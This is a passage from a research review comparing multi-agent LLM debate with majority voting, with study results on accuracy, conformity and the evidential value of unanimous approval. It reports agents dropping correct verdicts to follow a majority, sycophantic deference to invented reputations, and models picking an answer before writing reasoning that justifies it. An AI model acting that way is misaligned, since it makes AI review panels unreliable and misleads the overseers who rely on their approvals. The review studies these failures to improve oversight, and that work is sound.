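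Hu and colleagues prove that a debated answer is right more often than the initial majority under four assumptions. First, the true concept makes right answers, and the task itself, more probable than any other concept does. Second, no agent rules out the true concept in advance. Third, the agents' responses are independent given the concept. Fourth, at least one response at round 0 fits the true concept better than any other concept. Later work calls such a response a correct seed.

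The last two assumptions are hard to meet. Copies of one model share many errors, and once the debate begins, each response may borrow from earlier ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases. The seed is also likely to be missing when every instance starts with the same wrong answer, which is when the check is most needed.

In their experiments, debate beat the vote for all four models on LLMBar, a test in which models judge how well responses follow instructions. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, however, debate scored 4.4 points below the vote with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.8 points below it with Llama-3.1-8B. The theorem's assumptions evidently do not always hold.

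Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories are compatible. In their account, debate among symmetric agents neither raises nor lowers accuracy on average, but seeding the debate with a correct answer breaks the symmetry and helps agents correct their errors.

A correct seed cannot explain the whole difference, though. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, at least one of them starts with the right answer 99% of the time, yet debate is still neutral in the counting model. Hu and colleagues prove that agents do better after a round with a correct seed than after a round without one. This also holds in the counting model. In the worked example, the agent's chance of being right was 0.57 with one right peer and 0.43 with none, both below the 0.6 it started with.

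The two theories make different assumptions about how much weight each response gets. Choi and colleagues give every response the same weight, regardless of its reasoning. Hu and colleagues let the reasoning affect the weight and assume that agents weigh it correctly, as Bayes' rule requires. Whether debate beats a vote therefore depends on whether real models recognise better arguments, and neither proof can show whether they do.

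Yoa and colleagues used their account to design a system that needs less computation. A leading agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its own answer suggest that it is unsure. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent. Their proof that this improves accuracy assumes the disputed point, namely that reading a correct response helps the leader and that the leader does no worse when no peer has one.

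### Do models respond to the argument or only to the answer?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested this point directly with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. From each model's debates on two benchmarks, they sampled 50 in which the agents had started with both right and wrong answers. They then took one explanation that supported a right answer and another of the same length that supported a wrong one, and removed every statement of the answer from both. On both benchmarks, both models favoured the right answer more after reading the correct explanation than after reading the wrong one. The content of an argument therefore affects these models, so a count of answers alone doesn't fully describe how they respond to debate.

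Whether this helps the group depends on how many answers the debate repairs and how many it spoils. Zhao and colleagues define recoverable headroom, $H$, as the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer at round 0 but the majority is wrong. Let $V$ be the share on which the vote is right and $N$ the share on which no agent is right. Then

$$\text{gain over the vote} = H R + N I - V L$$

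Here $R$ is the fraction of the headroom that debate recovers, $I$ is the fraction of questions in $N$ on which debate finds a new right answer, and $L$ is the fraction of the vote's right answers that debate makes wrong.

For example, suppose that out of 100 questions the vote gets 70 right, a minority has the right answer on 15, and nobody has it on the remaining 15. A debate that recovers 40% of the minority's right answers gains six questions. If it also overturns 5% of the vote's right answers, it loses three or four and still beats the vote. If it overturns 10%, it loses seven and does worse than the vote. Because the vote is right on most questions, overturning even a small share of its right answers can cancel the gain from recovering a much larger share of the minority's.

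One of their experiments shows both effects. They made slightly different agents by adding small random changes to Qwen3-4B's weights and picked four with complementary strengths. On questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, the initial vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one agent was right 84.0% of the time. Five rounds of debate raised the vote's accuracy to 76.3%, but the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell to the same 76.3%. No agent was then right on any question that the vote got wrong, so a better judge choosing among the agents' final answers could not have improved on the vote.

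Zhao and colleagues also compared four unmodified copies in debate with a vote of twenty independent answers, under what they call a unified computation budget. Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from a set of 60 questions on morals, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, debate did better on computer science and accounting but worse on both mathematical benchmarks.

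A group might also gain because a final judge reads several answers, even if the agents never exchange them. To test this, Zhao and colleagues applied the same last step, a vote followed by a judge, after each round. This step raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the initial answers, but accuracy reached 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three. Interaction therefore added about two points in these groups. In mathematics, OLMo's groups had room to gain between three and six points, but debate still lowered their scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

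### Comparisons that account for computation

An agent in a debate answers the same question several times, and a second attempt may help even if the agent reads nobody else's answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of reading other answers with a control called independent reflection, in which agents reconsider their own answers for as many rounds without seeing one another's. In another control, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three conditions, each group of ten copies of one model worked for three rounds, and a vote decided the final answer.

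| Percentage correct | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Independent reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard maths | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard maths | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard maths | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exam questions | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard exam questions | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard exam questions | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

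Debate scored below independent reflection in all six cases. It was significantly worse than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. It also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to read the output of nine others. The comparison therefore gave debate an advantage in compute. A single agent given ten times the usual limit for checking its own work was at least as accurate as debate and still used far fewer tokens.

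Ministral did poorly in mathematics because its agents abandoned right answers. Agents that had the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. At the end of the debate, at least one agent was right on 53.0% of the problems, but the group was right on only 20.7%. Qwen's agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, but the group still did worse than with reflection.

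The design gave arguments little chance to help. Agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn in mathematics, and the system cut each explanation to about 140 tokens before passing it on, so a peer might see a wrong total without the line that contained the error.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), a study from Stanford University, did hold the amount of computation fixed. It gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before its final answer. The questions required several facts in sequence. In the debate condition, two agents answered, each criticised the other's answer, and another model chose the final answer. The averages cover two benchmarks and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

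| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Several answers, judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At the lowest limit the models barely reasoned, so debate's lead there is weak evidence about normal use. At higher limits the single agent did slightly better. Debate was the most consistently strong of the multi-agent designs, and it usually beat the design in which a judge picked one of several independent answers. Tran and Kiela did not test a plain vote, so their results are better evidence on whether using several agents is worthwhile than on whether debate beats voting.

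Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single agent. An agent's message to another is based on the context it has read, so by the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, the message cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as any group that works from messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and a second agent may notice something the first overlooked. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a multi-agent pipeline that worked in steps outperformed the single agent, but they did not test debate under that condition.

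### Which tasks favour consensus and which a vote?

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for reaching the final decision in a debate, using groups of three Llama 3 8B agents. Under the consensus rules, the agents talked until a majority, a supermajority or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds and then chose among the proposed answers. These votes differ from the votes at round 0 because the agents had already influenced one another.

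Consensus did better on all three knowledge benchmarks, by 2.8 points on average. Voting did better on reasoning, by 13.2 points on average, but its lead was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension, and only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of inference. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that repeated agreement filters out individual factual errors, while a vote lets agents explore several lines of reasoning. Debates averaged 1.4 rounds under consensus and 3.4 under voting, so some of the difference in scores may come from debate length.

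Other experiments only partly support the division between knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B did better with debate in medicine and with a vote in mathematics, but Llama3.1-8B did better with a vote in both. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, debate did not help with hard exam questions either.

Some of the reading questions had no answer in the text. On these, consensus beat voting and the stricter rules did best, so a demanding rule may help an acceptance step when the right response is to withhold an answer. With approval voting, in which each agent may approve any number of answers, the group failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases, often because agents approved everything. An acceptance step that asks reviewers only whether a sub-result is acceptable could have the same problem.

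Kaesberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell slightly as they added rounds before the vote and rose slightly as they added agents. Results improved by up to 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before reading any of the others.

### Do the results hold for stronger models?

Most of these experiments used models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the choice of model seems to affect the result. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from interaction with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. In tests by Hu and colleagues on BIG-Bench, the smaller Qwen and Llama models did clearly worse with debate, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did 0.8 points better, a difference well within the margin of error.

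The strongest model Tran and Kiela tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. With it, debate beat the ordinary single agent by three to five points on the harder of their two benchmarks at every token limit from 500 upward. When they told the single agent to consider possible ambiguities before answering, debate's average lead fell to about 1.6 points. They also ran several generations of Gemini without a token limit. The single agent kept up with a multi-agent pipeline as the models improved, but that pipeline worked in steps and didn't use debate.

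These results raise the same doubts about the cost of multi-agent systems with a much stronger model. They do not include a comparison between debate and a plain vote, so the small-model results are only weak evidence of which would do better with the frontier models of 2026.

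## Why do debaters come to agree without checking?

In the invoicing example, instances A and B approve the faulty function and instance C rejects it. Suppose all three approve after one exchange. A and B may have shared a mistake from the start. C may have given in because it was outnumbered, which researchers call conformity, or because the system had introduced A as the more reliable reviewer. C might also have changed its verdict if the system had asked it to look again without showing it the other reviews.

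Readers can rarely tell from the transcript which of these happened, because C will write a justification for its new verdict either way. Researchers therefore compare debates with control runs in which agents see nothing from their peers, verdicts without reasons, or made-up verdicts. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons in detail, and their findings partly conflict on why agents come to agree.

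### Seven judges and one exchange

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct. Other models had written the programs to solve two sets of coding exercises, whose full test suites determined the right verdicts. The judges voted once on their own and then debated for three rounds. In each round, a judge read the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and voted again. It saw no names, so it could not defer to a particular model.

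The table covers the 291 programs on which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Judges' votes that changed | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no exchange) | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The judges made almost all their changes in the first exchange, and these changes corrected the panel's decision on only two programs. Shu also checked the direction of each change on the 323 programs still usable after round 1. Excluding six changes where the other judges were tied, 260 of 270 (96.3%) went toward the majority the judge had just seen.

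A single judge does fairly well by joining the majority, which was right on about 91% of the split votes among the 291 programs. But the panel gains nothing when dissenters switch, because its decision stays the same.

After debate, the judges no longer disagreed when the majority was wrong. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and all seven judges agreed on 8 of those. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. In one case, a judge had correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

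Dissent before the debate was only a weak sign of error on these programs. By Shu's figures, the majority was wrong on 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. Shu argues that two-thirds of the panel's errors had drawn dissent before the debate erased it, but this overstates the loss. Three-fifths of all the votes were split, so most errors would have fallen on split votes even if dissent had been unrelated to error. Close votes were a better sign of error. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest.

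### A test result as one vote among seven

Close votes also matter because they are the only ones that a single new piece of evidence can change. Shu ran a fixed fifth of each program's tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result, pass or fail, repeating this for each of the seven judges on all 291 programs (2,037 substitutions). A substitution could change the majority only if the judges had split 4–3. Ten programs had such a split before the debate, two after the first round and none after that.

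At round 0, the test result changed the panel's decision in 8 of the 2,037 substitutions, and each change was a correction. After any round of debate, it changed no decisions. The 8 corrections come from only two programs, each counted four times because replacing any of the four judges in the majority had the same effect, so they are weak evidence that the tests helped. The evidence that close votes disappeared is much stronger. Without close votes, no single vote can change the outcome, however good the evidence behind it.

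### The programs that dropped out

These comparisons leave out more than half of the 600 programs because Shu permanently removed a program once any judge's reply contained no readable verdict. That left 323 programs after round 1 and 291 after round 3. The panel had been more divided on the programs removed in round 1, 31.1% of which had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. It had also been less accurate on them, at 70.8% compared with 92.0%.

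The results therefore come mainly from easy programs and provide little evidence about how debate affects hard ones, where a check would be most useful. Following the same programs throughout at least avoids a worse distortion. Comparing all 600 programs at the start with the 323 that remained after round 1 would have exaggerated the first round's rise in agreement by about 13 points.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in round 1. Leaving it out gives a similar result, with unanimity rising from 55.4% to 95.3%, though this analysis also covers only 298 programs. Two repeat runs of the first exchange ended with 94.0% and 95.3% unanimity. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from one to seven.

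### How much agreement needs other agents?

To find out what had changed the judges' verdicts, Shu reran the first exchange with parts removed. In one control, the judges saw the others' real verdicts without reasons. In another, they saw only a request to take a careful second look. In a third, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications. These verdicts read "correct" 82% of the time, regardless of the program, to match the rate among real judges. The table compares all the conditions on 280 programs. The last two percentages are calculated from the shares of the increase that Shu reports.

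| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Nothing from other judges | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Having judges reconsider their verdicts without seeing the other judges' messages produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity that full debate produced. Showing them the other judges' verdicts without the reasons brought this to 91.5%. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by a further 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Judges changed roughly one verdict in ten in every condition, so the other judges' messages had little effect on how often verdicts changed.

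The displayed verdicts had more effect on the direction of the judges' changes. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes went toward the random majority. The judges followed a display that carried no information about the program they were judging, and the stock justifications contained nothing that could have persuaded them.

Agreement that arises from a second look is harder to interpret. A judge that looks again may find its own mistake, which would be a real check. But the judges had to put their verdict on the first line of the reply, so any written explanation came after the decision. Seven models may also change their answers in the same direction when a prompt suggests reconsidering them. Kohli's nine judges became slightly more alike when asked to reason step by step, even without any contact.

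### Three copies of one model

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied the more common case of a homogeneous panel. Three copies of one model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, answered questions on knowledge, morals and safety and revised their answers over three rounds. The control was independent reflection, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments. The benchmark has 2,400 questions, of which 1,700 have a reference answer, and the experiment ran for twelve rounds on a subset of 600.

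Debate was more accurate than a plain vote at round 0 by 1.2 points for both Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though the Llama gain could be chance. Debate increased the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by more than this. That share was 3.1 points higher than under reflection for Qwen, 3.6 points higher for Gemma and 7.4 points higher for Llama, where it was 19.2% compared with 11.8%.

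Reflection left far more disagreement here than it did among Shu's judges. On questions where the three copies initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Using the same formula as in the studies of round 0, Batra and colleagues calculated 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes for the debating groups and 1.70 to 2.10 for the reflecting groups.

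The majority usually won, though less consistently than among Shu's judges. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise, it moved to the lone agent's answer or a new one. With Qwen and Gemma, the initial majority won about equally often in groups that ended right and in groups that ended wrong, so following the majority did not in itself make debates go wrong.

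### Does an agent decide before it reasons?

An agent normally writes a page of reasoning before it changes its answer, which looks like checking. To test whether the reasoning caused the change, Batra and colleagues took replies in which an agent had switched answers, removed everything it had written, and made the model answer immediately after reading what its peers wrote. If the model still gave the new answer, the written reasoning could not have caused the change.

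With Qwen, 65.4% of the changes in debate were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% under reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. In many debate turns, then, the model uses its explanation to defend a choice it had already made on reading the other messages.

Two further tests on Qwen checked whether the method caused this. When neutral filler was inserted before the forced answer, the gap between debate and reflection remained. Inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to under 5, but mostly because the figure for reflection rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. This second test is hard to interpret because, on questions with only two options, anything that makes the model less likely to keep its old answer makes it more likely to choose the new one.

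A model that decides early may still have checked the argument, since it can take it in while reading. Batra and colleagues therefore measured how much each part of a peer's message shifted the odds that an agent would give the peer's answer rather than its own. With Qwen, the answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale they report, the reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined effect. The share was 60% for Gemma, and on moral and political questions it was between 66% and 70% for all three models.

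Arguments can strongly influence agents that are not good at telling sound arguments from weak ones. Zhao and colleagues found that correct explanations swayed two small models more than wrong ones did, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. That ability was evidently not enough to prevent the rise in unanimous wrong answers here.

### Deference to reputation

Batra and colleagues also described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by about 1.8 with Qwen, 2.4 with Llama and 6.7 with Gemma. Changing the status from member of the public to professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with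 no description.

Giving a track record more weight than a title is sensible if the record is accurate, but the experimenters had invented these descriptions and the models could not verify them. A developer who tells the panel that one reviewer is usually right therefore makes the panel more likely to accept that reviewer's mistakes.

Agents tend to favor whatever they believe they said before, right or wrong, and this works against conformity. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's text as the reading agent's own earlier answer, without changing a word, the odds of that answer rose by a factor of two to four.

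### Why do the two experiments disagree?

Shu found that reconsidering alone causes most of the agreement, and that seeing peers' verdicts without their reasoning causes most of the rest. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, however, agents who reconsider alone often continue to disagree, and peers' reasoning matters more than their answers. Several differences in experimental design could explain these conflicting results.

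The results differ partly because the studies counted different questions. The 36% figure for reflection covers only questions on which the copies started out divided. Over all 600 questions in the twelve-round test, Qwen's copies agreed on 83.6% after reflecting alone, the same as Shu's figure for a second look without peers. But the results still conflict on cases that started out divided. Of the 159 programs on which Shu's judges had been divided, at least 71% became unanimous after one second look. That is about twice the share among Batra and colleagues' groups, even though seven judges had to agree instead of three.

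Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, probably explains more. Shu set it to 0, so a judge gives the more probable verdict and changes it only if the new prompt makes the other one more probable. Batra and colleagues set it to 1.0, so an undecided copy may answer differently each time. Suppose three copies each choose between two answers and give the first with probability 0.7. All three will agree with probability $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$, however often they reconsider alone. This is close to the 36% that reflection reached, though the match may be a coincidence, since a model is more undecided on some real questions than on others.

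The two studies also set different limits on the length of arguments. Shu's judges wrote at most 400 tokens and read at most 400 characters from each peer, perhaps seventy words. Batra and colleagues' agents could write up to 2,048 tokens, and their peers read the whole message. A judge that sees only the opening of an argument will naturally be influenced mostly by the verdict attached to it.

Finally, the two studies measured influence in different ways, so their results about labels and reasons could both hold. An agent might favour its own answer by 3 to 2. With Qwen's average figures, seeing a contrary answer without reasons would shift the odds to 1.2 to 1 against its own answer, and seeing reasoning without an answer would shift them to about 2.5 to 1 against. At temperature 0 the agent would switch in either case, so a count of unanimous verdicts, like Shu's, would show no benefit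 from the reasoning. The difference would appear only with a surer agent, such as one that began at 3 to 1, which would keep its answer after seeing a bare contrary answer but switch after seeing the reasoning. Shu's cohort had lost most of its close votes, but individual judges who wavered would still have switched after seeing a few labels.

Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time. Running Shu's second-look control at temperature 1.0, with full-length arguments, would show how much of the conflict comes from the settings and how much from the models.

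### How often were the agents wrong together from the start?

Neither study focused on debates in which no agent had the right answer. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested debate methods on 13 datasets of text and images, then read 100 failed debates and sorted them by cause. In 65%, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which they call "collective delusion". In 17%, the right answer came up during the debate but the final step missed it. The remaining 18% were debates that decayed into repetition or broken formatting, and debates in which an agent with the right answer gave in to the others. Giving in, the failure that critics of debate discuss most, was therefore much less common than shared error.

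The label "collective delusion" may overstate the effect of the exchange, though. When several agents repeat one mistake, a reader of the transcript can't tell whether they would have made it alone. Instances already share many of their errors at round 0, so they can repeat the same mistake without having reinforced it in each other.

Batra and colleagues' control, in which models reflect without any exchange, allows a rough estimate of how much the exchange contributes to wrong agreement. When the majority was wrong at round 0, debate ended with unanimous agreement on that same wrong answer 76% of the time with both Qwen and Llama. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama. So more than half of these failures would probably have occurred without any exchange, and the exchange added 22 percentage points with Qwen and 33 with Llama.

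*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses a model borrowed from physics to separate each agent's own leaning from its response to its neighbours. The agent's own leaning was the stronger influence in all three open-weight models examined. The paper calls the result "consensus by shared preference" and recommends treating it as one agent's opinion amplified.

### When the majority is wrong

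If at least one agent has the right answer, the outcome depends on whether it keeps that answer and whether the others adopt it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked individual answers in debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, testing ten teams of three on common sense, exam questions and school maths. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The majority answer was less accurate after two rounds of debate than before in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, although many of the differences are within the margin of error.

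Debate hurt weak teams most. The score of a team with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on exam questions, lower than either model scored alone. The score of three GPT-4o-mini copies never changed by more than a point. A team with one agent of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence. It could also be ordinary caution, because an agent that stands alone against two others is usually wrong and cannot detect when it is the exception.

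Debaters might also agree out of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they already believe. Perhaps models learn this because human raters reward it in training, and it might carry over to other agents. One test used a new prompt that told the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers and should maximize it. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. This shows that the obvious remedy fails, but it is weak evidence against sycophancy as the cause, because an instruction to be correct gives an agent no new way to find out which answer is correct.

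Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found much better results on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle always lies, always tells the truth or may do either, and the agents must work out which from the characters' statements. Three agents discussed one character at a time and then revised their answers. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight.

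Even here, agents seldom corrected a mistake that most of them shared. When an agent started a round agreeing with a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so only 3.6% of the time in one team. These corrections were more strongly associated with a correct final solution than any other kind of change that Wu and colleagues tracked. Showing agents each other's confidence made no significant difference to accuracy or agreement.

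The large gains may not come entirely from the exchange. Wu and colleagues had no condition in which agents worked through the characters on their own, and a supervisor model, such as GPT-5, broke ties in the final vote. The tiebreaker cannot explain why individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles, but the extra time spent on each character might. The puzzles also suit debate unusually well, because an agent that doubts a claim has all the characters' statements to test it against.

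### What makes unchecked convergence more likely?

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a theory of when a slight common leaning becomes the view of the whole group. It adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Let $m$ be the group's average opinion, from $-1$ if every agent gives one answer to $+1$ if every agent gives the other. In a large group of identical agents, the average changes from round to round as

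$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\frac{J\,m(t) + h}{T}\right]$$

Here $J$ is how strongly agents conform, $h$ is each agent's own leaning, and $T$ is the amount of noise, which Okawa identifies with the sampling temperature. The $\tanh$ function is S-shaped and keeps the result between $-1$ and $+1$.

The behaviour changes at $T = J$. With $J = 1$ and a small leaning of $h = 0.05$, about 51% of agents answering alone give the favoured answer when noise is high ($T = 2$), and exchange raises this to less than 53%. When noise is low ($T = 0.5$), 55% give it alone. Successive exchanges raise the share to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97%, and it settles at 98%. The formula is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. In groups of three to ten agents, the change at the threshold is gradual, and mixing different agents makes it even more gradual.

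Okawa's experiments show the same pattern. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built stock portfolios, and groups of six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At temperatures below about 0.5, a preference for American stocks, or for answers written by the judges' own model, became a consensus within a round or two, and performance fell. At 0.8 and above, the groups resisted their initial bias better.

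A higher temperature doesn't always prevent convergence, however. Batra and colleagues' agents ran at 1.0 and still converged almost completely. In Okawa's terms, long and persuasive messages may have made $J$ large enough to overcome the noise. Mixing models isn't always enough either. Shu's seven judges came from seven providers and were almost unanimous after a single exchange, though they ran at temperature 0, where the theory predicts the strongest convergence.

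The kind of question also affects how readily debaters agree. With Qwen, debate raised unanimity over reflection by 37 points on moral dilemmas and 34 on public policy, where agents have no reference answer to test an argument against. On academic problems, debate raised unanimity by 20 points, but it was also 15 points more accurate than a plain vote. That accuracy gain did not appear in the other subject areas. An argument about an academic problem usually has steps that a reader can follow and redo. A sub-result whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as the design of a program or the importance of a finding, is closer to the policy questions.

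Models also differ in how easily others sway them. In Shu's first exchange, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the seven judges by how often they changed gave almost the same order when their peers' verdicts were random. A developer could therefore show candidate reviewers made-up votes before any real debate and see which reviewers follow them. Seven models is a small sample, however. A judge may also change often because its first verdicts were poor, so the test should compare how often a reviewer follows wrong votes with how often it follows right ones.

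## How much should agreement raise confidence in a result?

When a panel approves a sub-result, later steps often receive only a short certificate, such as "all three reviewers approved". That certificate should raise confidence a great deal if wrong results almost never get three approvals, but not at all if they get them as often as right results do.

The likelihood ratio turns this into a number:

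$$LR = \frac{P(\text{certificate} \mid \text{result right})}{P(\text{certificate} \mid \text{result wrong})}$$

After the review, the odds that the result is correct equal the odds before the review multiplied by this ratio. A panel that approves everything has a ratio of 1, so its approval doesn't change the odds.

### Three approvals, worked through

Suppose three agents review a claim that has a 50% chance of being right. Each approves 80% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones, so an approval is 4 times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. If the agents err independently, three approvals are $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ times as likely if the claim is right, and confidence rises to 64/65, or 98.5%. If the second and third agents copied the first, their approvals add no evidence, and confidence rises only to 80%.

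A small shared blind spot weakens the evidence from agreement nearly as much as copying does. Suppose that each of the three agents still approves 20% of wrong claims, but that 10% of wrong claims fool all three and the agents err independently on the rest. All three then approve 51.2% of right claims and 10.1% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 5.

The table extends each case to a task with twenty necessary steps. It assumes that steps fail independently and that the system redoes rejected work until all three agents approve it. The last two columns assume each step is right 95% of the time before review. Without review, a chain of twenty such steps succeeds 36% of the time.

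| Three approvals from | Ratio | Confidence, from 50% | All 20 steps right | Confidence, from 95% | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 64 | 98.5% | 73% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Agents with a 10% shared blind spot | 5.1 | 83.5% | 3% | 99.0% | 81% |
| One agent and two copiers | 4 | 80.0% | 1% | 98.7% | 77% |

The certificate is the same in all three rows. A system that treats copied approvals as independent estimates that its twenty-step chain has a 73% chance of success, when the actual chance is 1%. Starting from reliable steps makes this mistake less harmful but doesn't remove it.

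Adding reviewers doesn't fix the blind spot. If a share $s$ of wrong results would fool every member of the panel, the ratio for unanimous approval can't exceed $1/s$, which is 10 in this example. *LLMs as a Jury* uses the term "shared-error floor" for a similar quantity, the rate at which all members agree on one wrong answer, because no signal based on agreement can detect these errors.

The ratios of separate approvals multiply only if the approvals are conditionally independent, meaning that one agent's approval doesn't change the chance of another's, either among right results or among wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a vote count alone is enough only if the agents are also equally reliable. For example, two agents who are each right 60% of the time have a ratio of 1.5 per approval. If both approve a claim and an independent agent who is right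 90% of the time rejects it, the combined ratio is $1.5 \times 1.5 / 9 = 0.25$. A claim that started at even odds is then four times as likely to be wrong as right, even though most of the agents approved it.

Ignoring shared errors can make a lopsided vote look like much stronger evidence than it is. In an illustration from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges vote eight to two for one response, but three of the eight share a blind spot. If each vote had a ratio of 4 and all were independent, the margin of six would give a ratio of $4^6 = 4{,}096$. If the three judges with the blind spot amount to one vote, the margin is four and the ratio is $4^4 = 256$. The paper warns that the number of effective votes does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, so using that number as the exponent would not be a reliable general correction. The paper instead proposes a filter that discounts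 agreement among judges with correlated errors, but this requires a small set of trusted answers to decide when the filter is better than a plain majority.

### What was unanimity worth in two real panels?

Kohli's nine judges, who never saw one another's answers, labelled 1,000 MNLI items. Their majority was right on 720 and wrong on 280. They were unanimous on 290 (40.3%) of the right verdicts and 29 (10.4%) of the wrong ones, so unanimity multiplied the odds that the verdict was right by about 3.9. Kohli does not report this factor; it and the other factors in the table are calculated from the published counts. The table covers the 889 items on which the judges used no more than two of the three labels.

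| Vote | Items | Majority right | Prediction for independent judges | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 99.99% | 3.9 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% | 1.4 |
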